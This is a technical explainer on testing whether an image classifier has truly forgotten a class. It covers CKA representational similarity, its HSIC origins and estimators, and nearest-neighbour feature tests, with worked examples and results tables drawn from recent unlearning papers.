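# Using CKA similarity and nearest-neighbour retrieval to test whether a model has forgotten a class

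## Class unlearning and the three networks that are compared

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", so a company may have to delete someone's photographs, but deleting the files doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them. Developers also want to undo training on mislabelled, biased or outdated data.

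In class unlearning, a model must forget every training example of one or more classes. Researchers mostly study it in image classifiers, where labels make the result easy to check. The standard dataset CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If a classifier trained on these photographs must forget "cat", the 5,000 cat photographs are the forget set and the other 45,000 are the retain set.

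Three networks come into the comparison:

- The original network, θo, learned from all 50,000 images, cats included.
- The retrained network, θr, has the same architecture and training recipe, but its training starts from scratch and uses only the retain set.
- The unlearned network, θu, is what an unlearning method makes out of θo.

The cat photographs cannot have influenced θr, because it was never trained on them. But retraining is slow and expensive, and an owner who received a deletion request every week could hardly afford it. θr is therefore mainly a benchmark for research. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) treats it as the gold standard that an unlearned network should match, as does most of the field, though some researchers dispute the choice.

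### Features and the final layer

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written φ, consists of nearly all the layers, and it turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), the image's features. In ResNet-18, the 18-layer network that most of these experiments use, the list has 512 entries. The final layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

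Here $w_k$ is a list of weights for class k, and the bias $b_k$ is a number that raises or lowers the logit of class k by the same amount for every image. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

This structure makes one kind of forgetting very easy. Subtracting a constant β from the cat bias of θo lowers every image's cat logit by β and changes no other logit. If β is larger than the widest margin by which the cat logit exceeds the next-highest logit on any image, the model never predicts "cat", so its accuracy on cats is exactly 0%. For example, if a photograph of a tabby has a logit of 9 for cat, 6 for dog and less for everything else, setting β = 15 lowers the cat logit to −6 and the model predicts "dog".

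Accuracy on the other nine classes cannot fall. A horse that θo labelled correctly still has "horse" as its highest logit, and a dog that θo mistook for a cat now gets the runner-up label, which may well be correct. The features of every image, including cats, are unchanged because the edit acts after the network has computed them.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, tested this exact edit, which they called BiasShift, as a warning about evaluation rather than a method to use. On CIFAR-10 with β = 15, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 93.2% to 0%, while accuracy on the retained classes rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%. The edit also worked on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

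The cat bias is now far below the rest, but that does not expose the trick, because retraining without cats produces a similar pattern. During training with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the bias of class k on one image is $p_k - 1$ if the image belongs to class k and $p_k$ if it does not, where $p_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class. With no cats in the data, the cat gradient is always positive, so every plain gradient step lowers the cat bias. Zheng and colleagues also found markedly lower biases for the forgotten classes in their retrained network. θr therefore scores 0% on cats almost automatically, and the same score in θu is only weak evidence that θu resembles θr.

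### What output-level tests measure

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set images that the network still labels correctly. The target for a forgotten class is 0%, because θr scores 0%. Retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set, and it should stay high. Many papers also report both figures on test images that no network trained on, to check whether the network fails on cats in general or only on the 5,000 in the forget set.

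Membership inference tests whether an attacker could tell that a given image was in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident on images they trained on, so the attacker fits a small classifier to the network's confidence scores on known training and test images, then applies it to the forget set. Some papers report the share of forgotten images that the attack classifies as training data, where lower is better, while Kim and colleagues report a score that rises as more of them are classified as test data.

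All of these tests start from the logits or from probabilities computed from them. None of them uses φ(x), so none can tell a network with new features from one with a new final layer. Seo, Kim and Han (2025), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, made the point by experiment. They froze the feature extractor of θo and fine-tuned the final layer alone on a small part of the retain set. On CIFAR-10 the results, averaged over five choices of forgotten class, were:

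| Network | Forget accuracy | Forgotten images that the attack takes for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.9% | 91% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 37% |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 0.0% | 0% |

The attack's 37% success rate on the network that never had the data is better treated as the target, so the network with the old features misses it at 0%. A paper that uses only the usual rule that lower is better would still rank the network with the old features first. The 2024 preprint of *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* reports a plainer case in an appendix, where training the final layer to be less confident, without trying to unlearn anything, cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 2%.

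A more careful final-layer edit does well on finer comparisons too. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) trained only the final layer to reproduce the outputs of θo with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds, about 30 to 60 times less than the five published methods they compared it with. It ranked first of the six methods on membership inference and second on how close its output probabilities were to those of θr. *UnAct* (2026) proposes its own unlearning method and includes a crude mask of the forgotten logit as a baseline. On its measure of distance from retraining, the mask scored 0.09 on one dataset and the proposed method scored 0.08.

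Published methods also work nearly as well when they can change only the final layer. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran several of them twice, once on the whole network and once on the final layer alone. Random labelling on CIFAR-10 reached 0% forget accuracy both ways, with retain accuracy of 92.9% for the whole network and 93.4% for the final layer. These results don't show whether the methods change the features much when free to do so, but evidence from ImageNet suggests that many leave them mostly unchanged.

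A perfect match in outputs would not settle the question. The final layer maps 512 features to ten logits, so it ignores at least 502 independent directions in feature space. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses this to build a counterexample from θr by adding a fixed vector from one of the ignored directions to the features of every forgotten image. The new network gives the same outputs as θr on every image in the dataset, but its features for the forgotten class are different. The theorem is modest by the researchers' own account, since it shows only that such networks exist. The experiments with the final layer show that they are also easy to make.

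### What a retrained network does with cats

If the features matter, we need to know what they look like for a successfully forgotten class. θr maps every image to 512 numbers, so a cat photograph gets features like any other image. Whatever the network learned about fur, ears and legs from dogs, deer and horses presumably applies to cats as well.

Seo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on nine CIFAR-10 classes and plotted its features for all ten. Features of the unseen class were scattered among those of the nine seen classes, mostly near the classes it resembled. When the training data included the tenth class, its features formed a separate cluster. On this view, unlearning should reverse that change and return the forgotten class's features to the regions of the retained classes.

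Flattened plots of a 512-dimensional space can mislead, so they also defined a number, dimensional alignment. Let $F_f$ be the table of features for the forget set, with one column per image, and let P be the projection onto the main directions in which the retain set's features vary. Then

$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{\lVert F_f F_f^{\top} P \rVert}{\lVert F_f F_f^{\top} \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is near 1 when the forgotten images use the same directions as the retained ones, and near 0 when they have directions to themselves. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.34 for θo and 0.79 for θr. The gap was narrower on CIFAR-100 (0.50 and 0.74) and on Tiny-ImageNet (0.59 and 0.73), perhaps because a class among a hundred or more has less room to itself in the first place.

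A network retrained without a class assigns images of that class to the retained classes, and which ones it chooses depends on the class removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) removed automobiles from CIFAR-10 and found that the retrained network mostly labelled them as trucks, and that the two classes merged into one cluster in a plot of the features. They then trained a simple classifier to identify trucks from the truck logit alone. It accepted 90% of automobile images in the retrained networks, but fewer than 10% in networks unlearned with SalUn and SCRUB. A more sensitive output-level test can therefore expose some failures that forget accuracy misses, though it still uses only the logits. Jeon and colleagues saw a forgotten CIFAR-10 class scatter over several clusters instead of joining one. Automobiles clearly resemble one of the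 other nine classes, while other classes may resemble several or none. Cats would probably be grouped mostly with dogs, but that is a guess from the automobile result.

In a network retrained without a class, images of that class lie among the retained classes but can still be told apart from them. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, froze the features of networks retrained without certain CIFAR-100 classes and trained a new linear classifier on them with labelled examples of the missing classes. It recognised 75.5% of the test images from those classes. The same procedure on a network with random, untrained weights reached 4.6%, so the ability comes from training on the other classes. Networks that were more accurate in general also did better on the missing classes. A network's features can thus separate cats from dogs reasonably well even if it was never trained on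 cats, so finding cat-like structure in θu does not by itself prove that the structure came from the cat photographs.

### The unlearning methods

The methods that appear in the experiments take different routes from θo to θu. The following use only the forget set, at least in the form that Kim and colleagues tested:

- Gradient ascent changes the weights so as to increase the loss on forgotten images, the reverse of ordinary training.
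- Random labelling trains the network on the forgotten images with labels drawn at random from other classes.
- Pseudo-labelling (PL) gives each forgotten image the label that θo ranks highest once the forgotten classes are out of the running, so that a cat might become a dog, and trains on that.
- SalUn, as Gao and colleagues describe it, improves on random labelling by updating only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

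Others draw on the retain set as well:

- Fine-tuning simply continues training on the retain set and counts on the network to lose what it no longer practises.
- DUCK moves the features of each forgotten image towards the average features of the nearest wrong class.
- SCRUB uses θo as a teacher. The unlearned network learns to agree with it on retained images and to disagree on forgotten ones.
- Contrastive unlearning trains on comparisons between images, with the aim of pulling the forget set and the retain set apart in feature space.

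Three more come from outside that benchmark:

- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) estimates which weights are most important to the forget set and shrinks them, with no further training.
- Amnesiac belongs, in the grouping of Seo and colleagues, with the methods that deliberately feed the network wrong answers for the forgotten data.
- POUR aims at the features directly. One version, POUR-P, applies a projection to the layer just before the final one and leaves all earlier layers as they were, according to Yong and colleagues.

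### Two questions about the features

The features that the three networks produce for the same images can be used to test whether θu is still similar to θo and whether it has become similar to θr. If unlearning only lowers the output bias for cats, the features of θu are identical to those of θo, whatever its accuracy on cats. However, a difference from θo doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, since enough gradient ascent will ruin the features for cats, dogs and trucks alike and leave the network useless. The comparison with θr is therefore also needed, although retraining takes a lot of compute.

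## How CKA measures the similarity of two networks

Two networks that classify images in the same way can produce features that look unrelated, so comparing them entry by entry does not work. For example, the 17th of the 512 features in θo may be high for pictures with pointed ears. If the network is trained again from another random seed, the 203rd feature may be high for pointed ears instead, and the 17th may be high for water.

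Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how each network relates images to one another. If θo gives two tabbies similar features and a truck very different ones, a tester can check whether another network does the same, whichever features it uses. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) brought the measure into the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They were partly inspired by neuroscience, where researchers compare brain areas, individuals and species using tables of similarities between stimuli.

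### The computation

A tester computes CKA in four steps:

1. Feed the same n images to both networks and record the features. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per feature. The tables may have different numbers of columns, but row i must belong to the same image in both.
2. Subtract from every column its mean over the n images, so that each feature averages zero.
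3. Form the Gram matrices $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. Each has n rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the features of images i and j. It is positive if the two images differ from the average image in similar ways, and negative if they differ from it in opposite ways.
4. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices.

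In symbols, the last step is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\lVert K\rVert_F \, \lVert L\rVert_F}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products and $\lVert K\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If one writes out each Gram matrix as a single list of n² numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when one Gram matrix is a positive multiple of the other.

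There is a second way to write linear CKA, which gives exactly the same number:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The matrix $Y^{\top}X$ has one entry for each pair of features, one from each network, which measures how strongly the two features vary together across the images. The numerator is a sum of squares, so the score cannot be negative. This form also takes less computation when there are many images. For the 5,000 cats of CIFAR-10, each Gram matrix has 25 million entries, while $Y^{\top}X$ has 262,144 for two networks with 512 features each.

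### An example with four images

Real feature vectors are too long to follow by hand, so take three networks with a single feature each, and show them two cats and two dogs:

| Network | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Unlearned | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Retrained | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each row already averages to zero, so step 2 changes nothing. The original network's feature separates cats from dogs. The unlearned network's feature still does, though less evenly. The retrained network's feature groups cat 1 with dog 1 and cat 2 with dog 2, perhaps because cat 1 and dog 1 were photographed indoors and the other two outdoors.

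With one feature, each entry of a Gram matrix is just the product of two of these numbers. The original network's matrix has 4 for every pair of the same species and −4 for every mixed pair. The unlearned network's matrix is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & -2 & -4 \\ 2 & 1 & -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 & 1 & 2 \\ -4 & -2 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Corresponding entries in the unlearned and original networks' matrices always have the same sign. Their products add up to 144, and the matrices' Frobenius norms are 10 and 16, so the CKA score is 144/160 = 0.90. For the unlearned and retrained networks, the products mostly cancel and add up to only 4. The norms are 10 and 4, so the score is 4/40 = 0.10. The CKA score between the original and retrained networks is 0.

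When each network has a single feature, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two features. The correlation between the original and unlearned rows is 12/√160, or about 0.95, and its square is 0.90. Squaring also removes the sign, so an unlearned network with the features −2, −1, 1 and 2 would get the same two scores. This is sensible because that network separates the same images by the same amounts.

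### Where the measure comes from

CKA grew out of a test for statistical independence. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, proposed the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to detect whether two sets of measurements have anything to do with each other. It starts from kernels, functions that assign a similarity to any two items. The plain dot product is the linear kernel. If K and L are now the tables of similarities before any centring, the usual estimate is

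$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of n ones. Multiplying a similarity table by H on both sides subtracts its row and column means. For the linear kernel, this has the same effect as centring the features in step 2.

HSIC grows when the features grow, so doubling every number in one network would raise it. Dividing by each table's HSIC with itself removes that dependence, and the result is CKA in its general form:

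$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, used this normalised quantity to learn a good kernel for a prediction task. They proved that a kernel with high alignment has effective predictors, for both classification and regression. Kornblith and colleagues then applied it to pairs of networks. They also pointed out that the linear version is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which statisticians had used since the 1970s.

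A CKA of 0.90 between θu and θo means that the two tables of similarities point in nearly the same direction. It doesn't mean that 90% of the information about cats is still there, because HSIC is not an estimate of mutual information, as Kornblith and colleagues noted.

### Formulas in the unlearning papers

Three of the unlearning papers that rely on CKA print formulas that need care. Kim and colleagues give it as

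$$\frac{\lVert\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\rVert_F^2 \cdot \lVert\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)\rVert_F^2}$$

with squares that the standard form lacks and without its square root. HSIC is a single number, so the norms do nothing, and the squares spoil the normalisation. The original network in the example would score about 0.001 against itself instead of 1, and doubling its features would change the score again. Kim and colleagues treat 1 as a perfect match throughout, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in their calculations.

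Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), who introduced the POUR projection method, and Yong and colleagues both print the Gram-matrix formula without mentioning centring (step 2). Both groups probably centred their features, since they cite Kornblith and colleagues, who assume centred columns from the outset, and a convergence result in the POUR paper also assumes centred features. But a reader who applies the printed formula to raw features will get very different numbers.

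ResNet features show why. The last layers before the classifier set negative values to zero and then average, so the features are never negative and their means are well above zero. Adding 10 to every number in the four-image example imitates this:

| Pair of networks | CKA with centring | Same formula without centring |
|---|---|---|
| Original and unlearned | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Unlearned and retrained | 0.10 | 0.976 |
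| Original and retrained | 0.00 | 0.952 |

Without centring, the large shared mean swamps the differences between images, and all three networks look nearly the same.

### Which changes CKA ignores

Linear CKA stays the same if one network's features all shift by a fixed vector, because centring removes the shift. It also stays the same under any rotation or reflection of the feature space, since these preserve dot products between the images' feature vectors. Reordering the features is a special case, so the score doesn't change if the feature for pointed ears moves from position 17 to 203. Scaling every feature by the same factor doesn't change the score either.

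Linear CKA can change when a linear map is applied to a network's features, even if the map only stretches one feature. Suppose a network has two features, one that separates the species, with values (2, 2, −2, −2) on four images, and one that separates indoors from outdoors, with values (1, −1, 1, −1). A second network has the same features, except that its indoor feature is four times larger. Its final layer can undo the change by dividing the matching weights by four, so the two networks can give exactly the same logits for every image even though their linear CKA is only 0.47.

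That looks like a defect, and some researchers have preferred measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map. The best known is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of one network's features that correlate best with combinations of the other's. It would give the two networks above a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues gave several reasons against using such measures.

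If a network has at least as many features as there are images, and no image's features are a linear combination of the others', a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps provably gives the same score whatever the features are. This is because some invertible linear map can then turn almost any table of features into almost any other. This can easily happen in class unlearning. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images and ResNet-18 has 512 features, so CCA, which ignores these maps, would give the same score for almost any features if computed on the forget set alone.

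Another reason is that gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a feature changes what a network goes on to learn. Rotating the features does not, at least for networks whose random starting weights have no preferred direction. We can therefore expect networks trained from different seeds to differ by rotations, and a comparison between θu and a separately trained θr has to ignore them. This matters less when comparing θu with θo, because unlearning starts from the weights of θo.

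Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks from different seeds have similar directions of largest variation, and CKA gives these the most weight. Write $\lambda_i$ for the amount of variation along the i-th main direction of the first network and $u_i$ for the pattern of values, scaled to length 1, that the images have along it. With $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ for the second network,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \,(u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

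If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, CKA gives a match on it a hundred times as much weight. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class, in the 64-feature layer just before the classifier. A high score over all classes can therefore come mostly from the separation between classes rather than from finer differences.

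### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether such measures work across random initialisations by training ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each with a different seed. For every layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy. With a good measure, this should be the layer at the same depth.

Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. CCA's accuracy was 1.4% with averaged correlations and 10.6% with averaged squared correlations, no better than guessing. Predicting one layer's features from the other's by linear regression reached 45.4%. HSIC without the normalisation reached 22.2%, so the normalisation matters a good deal.

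The contrast was much weaker in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where every measure did reasonably well and one form of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. The test also has limited relevance to unlearning, because all ten networks were trained on the same ten classes. It shows that CKA can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, but not how CKA scores change when one network has never seen a class.

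Yong and colleagues repeated their unlearning measurements with SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first discards directions with little variation. In the last two of the four layers they examined, two networks retrained with different seeds scored lower against each other under SVCCA than under CKA. That score is the standard for a good match, so lowering it made the unlearned networks look closer to retraining than they did under CKA. The researchers kept CKA for this reason.

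### Choices that change the score

A CKA score for two networks depends on the tester's choice of images, layer, kernel, estimator and reference network.

The choice of images matters most when testing a forgotten class. On the forget set alone, centring subtracts the mean of the cat features, so the score depends only on how the cats lie relative to each other, not on whether they lie among the dogs or far from everything else. Yong and colleagues built a network by adding a fixed vector to the retrained features of every forgotten image. Centring on the forget set removes the vector, so forget-set CKA with θr is exactly 1. Retain-set CKA is also 1, since the features of the retained images did not change. CKA would show the difference only if computed on a set that mixes forgotten and retained images.

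Computing CKA on a mix of forgotten and retained images also has a drawback, because the score can mostly reflect how well the network has kept the retained classes. If a tester uses the whole CIFAR-10 training set and cats are the forgotten class, 81% of the entries in a Gram matrix compare two retained images, 18% compare a cat with a retained image, and 1% compare two cats. Le et al. and Yong et al. report CKA separately for the forget set and the retain set, which at least prevents an average from hiding damage to the retained classes.

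Kim and colleagues want to see how far unlearning changes a network's features in general, including for tasks it was never trained on. They use ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, and three datasets from outside the training data. One of these, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. However, similarity scores on one dataset may not hold on another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision networks on 23 datasets and found that similarity scores varied most between datasets for pairs of networks that were moderately similar. Networks trained to predict labels, the kind used in class unlearning, were among the less consistent.

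Researchers usually measure CKA at the last layer before the classifier, since the logits come directly from it. Earlier layers are less likely to show forgetting. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 have similar early layers, so removing one class would hardly change them, and Yong and colleagues found much less separation between unlearning methods at earlier layers. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) propose a method that acts on several layers at once, and they also measure CKA at two earlier points within the last stage of the network.

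Even "the last layer before the classifier" can be ambiguous. For POUR-P, Le and colleagues take the features before the projection. The method does not change these features, so they leave out its CKA scores. Yong and colleagues take the features after the projection and report scores.

For the kernel, most unlearning papers use the linear one. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

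$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance. A small σ makes it fall quickly, so only close neighbours count and the score measures local structure. The linear kernel measures the overall layout. Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance between images, which also keeps the score independent of scale. In the layer-matching test, RBF CKA reached 99.3% with a fraction of 0.8 but 80.6% with 0.2. Over most of their experiments the two kernels gave similar results, and Ciernik and colleagues also found a close correlation between linear CKA and a narrow RBF version. Forgetting might be an exception, if an unlearning method scrambles a cat's nearest neighbours and leaves the broad layout alone, but these experiments did not test for that.

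The estimator becomes a practical problem with large datasets. A full Gram matrix for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 2.5 billion entries, and the feature form still needs the activations of every image in memory, which is hard for early layers with tens of thousands of activations per image. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, solved this by working in small batches. They computed HSIC separately in each of k batches, averaged, and took the ratio only at the end:

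$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_i, L_i)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_i, K_i)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_i, L_i)}}$$

The ordinary HSIC estimate is biased in small samples, so they replaced it with an unbiased one. For a batch of n images, let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, which drops each image's similarity to itself. Then

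$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf{1}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right)$$

Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256, went through the test set ten times, and proved that the result converges to the value computed with the whole dataset in one batch. A simpler option is to use fewer images. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet. A forget set of 500 images from a single class is small and lacks variety, so their finding gives little reason to expect an accurate estimate from it.

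The last choice is which network to compare θu with. Lee and colleagues use θo and count a lower score as better. This needs no retraining, but a network with ruined features also scores low. The score between θr and θo is a more sensible target than 0, because both networks learned the retained classes and should have a lot in common. If θu is compared with θr instead, a higher score is better, and a network with ruined features still scores low, which now counts against it.

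Le and colleagues allow either θo or θr as the reference. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of retain-set CKA and a forgetting term, so a method has to do well on both. The forgetting term is 1 minus forget-set CKA if the reference is θo, and forget-set CKA if it is θr. Yong and colleagues use only retrained networks, but train ten with different seeds so that the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

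A score of 0.6 in one of these papers is therefore not comparable with 0.6 in another:

| Paper | Images | Where the features come from | Reference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ImageNet and three outside datasets | After average pooling | Original and retrained |
| Le and colleagues | Forget set and retain set, separately | Output of the feature extractor | Original or retrained |
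| Lee and colleagues | Test images of the forgotten classes | Last layer before the classifier, plus two earlier blocks | Original |
| Yong and colleagues | Forget set and retain set, separately | Last layer before the classifier | Ten retrained networks, averaged |

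## Nearest-neighbour tests and what they have found

A CKA score sums over every pair of images, so a tester can't use it to tell what happened to any one image. Nearest-neighbour tests are more local because they use only the images whose features lie closest to those of a given image. If the original model θo places a photograph of a tabby among other tabbies, a tester can check whether the unlearned model θu still does.

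Researchers use four such procedures, and they detect different things:

| Procedure | What the tester does | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN accuracy on other data | Labels images from a new dataset by a vote of their neighbours | Whether the features are still useful in general |
| Neighbour retrieval | Lists the images closest to one query under each network | Which images one photograph resembles |
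| Mutual k-NN | Compares two networks' neighbour lists over many queries | Whether the two networks agree on which images are close |
| Nearest class centre | Assigns each image to the class with the closest mean features | Whether the forgotten class still has a region of its own |

The membership inference attack MIA-NN, from *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), has a similar name, but its "nearest neighbour" is the retained class closest to the forgotten one. It tests the model's outputs, much like the test that used the truck logit.

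### k-NN accuracy on other datasets

Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, picked 100 of its 1,000 classes at random and applied each unlearning method to them. They then tested the features on three datasets from outside the training data: the bird photographs of CUB, Office-Home (about 15,500 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object) and DomainNet-126 (126 classes, shown in photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art). For each dataset, the test works as follows:

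1. Run every image through the network and record its features.
2. Put 80% of the images in a gallery, with their labels, and keep the other 20% as queries.
3. For each query, find the five gallery images with the most similar features by cosine distance, and give the query the label that most of them have.
4. Report the share of queries that get the right label.

The network's weights do not change, so nothing needs training, and on CUB the calculation took 17 seconds. The results, in per cent, were:

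| Network | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
| Retrained | 77.3 | 36.9 | 82.0 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 80.3 | 43.3 | 84.0 |
| DUCK | 79.8 | 39.0 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.4 | 39.0 | 81.6 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 75.8 | 33.9 | 80.1 |
| SCRUB | 74.7 | 42.2 | 80.9 |
| Random labelling | 44.0 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| SalUn | 38.5 | 8.0 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.7 | 10.4 | 42.2 |

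A network that has forgotten nothing differs from the retrained one by only 2 to 6.5 points. The difference is larger than the noise, since the error margins for these two networks over five runs were below 0.3 points, but it leaves little room to rank methods that score between them.

Gradient ascent's k-NN score is 40 to 48 points below the retrained network's on two of the datasets. This gap reflects damage rather than selective forgetting, because the retrained network never saw the 100 classes either, and its features still work well on all three datasets. Gradient ascent also cut accuracy on the retained ImageNet classes from 80.1% to 11.4%. A ranking that treats a low k-NN score as a sign of forgetting would place gradient ascent among the best methods.

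Pseudo-labelling reduced forget accuracy from 79.2% to 1.0%, but its k-NN scores are within 0.1 points of the original network's, as one would expect if it changed little besides the final layer. Equal k-NN accuracy doesn't prove that the features are the same, though.

Kim and colleagues score each method by the absolute difference between its k-NN accuracy and that of the retrained network, and later combine this score with CKA. The score doesn't show whether a method's accuracy is above or below the retrained network's. On Office-Home, pseudo-labelling is 3.0 points above and SCRUB is 2.6 points below, so they get similar scores, even though pseudo-labelling's features are as useful as the original network's and SCRUB's have lost some quality.

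### Why the test is indirect

The queries need not include any images of a forgotten class. When a random tenth of the classes is removed, training on the remaining 900 still gives the model nearly all the features it needs for a new dataset. k-NN accuracy therefore measures general feature quality, and the forgotten classes affect it only to the extent that they contributed something the others did not.

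To make that contribution larger, Kim and colleagues chose the forgotten classes by their resemblance to the test data. They averaged the features of each class, compared the averages by cosine similarity, and removed the 100 ImageNet classes closest to those of one outside dataset. They repeated this for each dataset in turn:

| Network | Office-Home | CUB | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3 | 43.4 | 84.0 |
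| Retrained | 66.1 | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| SCAR | 78.1 | 38.5 | 82.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 76.2 | 37.3 | 83.3 |
| DUCK | 73.6 | 33.6 | 82.3 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 53.3 | 13.7 | 77.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.7 | 3.0 | 20.5 |

(SCAR, like DUCK, moves forgotten images towards the nearest wrong class.)

The gap between the original and retrained networks grows to 14.2 points on Office-Home and 19.5 on CUB, but only to 3.4 on DomainNet-126. Pseudo-labelling now keeps roughly 70 to 80% of the original network's advantage over the retrained one, and DUCK keeps about half. When the researchers removed 300 classes instead of 100, the retrained network fell to 55.1% on Office-Home and 14.0% on CUB, while pseudo-labelling stayed at 75.6% and 35.8%. These results are much better evidence that the features still contain what the network learned from the forgotten classes.

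However, damage to a network can be mistaken for forgetting. On CUB, the original network scores 19.5 points above the retrained one, and the network produced by gradient ascent scores 20.9 points below it, so the untouched and ruined networks are about equally far from the target. A tester also needs the sign of the gap and the accuracy on the retained classes.

### Conflicting results from a second study

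Lee and colleagues ran the same test with the same architecture, value of k and datasets. On Office-Home, their original network scored 80.3% and their retrained one 78.3%, similar to the earlier results. On CUB, the scores were 43.0% and 40.9%, a gap of 2.1 points compared with 6.5 in the earlier test. On DomainNet-126, the order was reversed, with the original network scoring 72.7% and the retrained one 83.1%.

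The 72.7% for the original network is probably a mistake. Eight of the ten unlearning methods started from that network and scored between 80.9% and 83.8%. It is unlikely that all eight improved the features by 8 to 11 points, especially as Kim and colleagues measured 84.0% for their original network.

Other differences between the two studies are harder to dismiss. Contrastive unlearning reached 33.9% on CUB in the first study and 50.4% in the second. That 16.5-point difference is more than twice the larger of the two gaps. The studies may have drawn different classes at random, and they tuned the methods separately. Whatever the cause, a gap of a few points in one study is weak evidence about a method.

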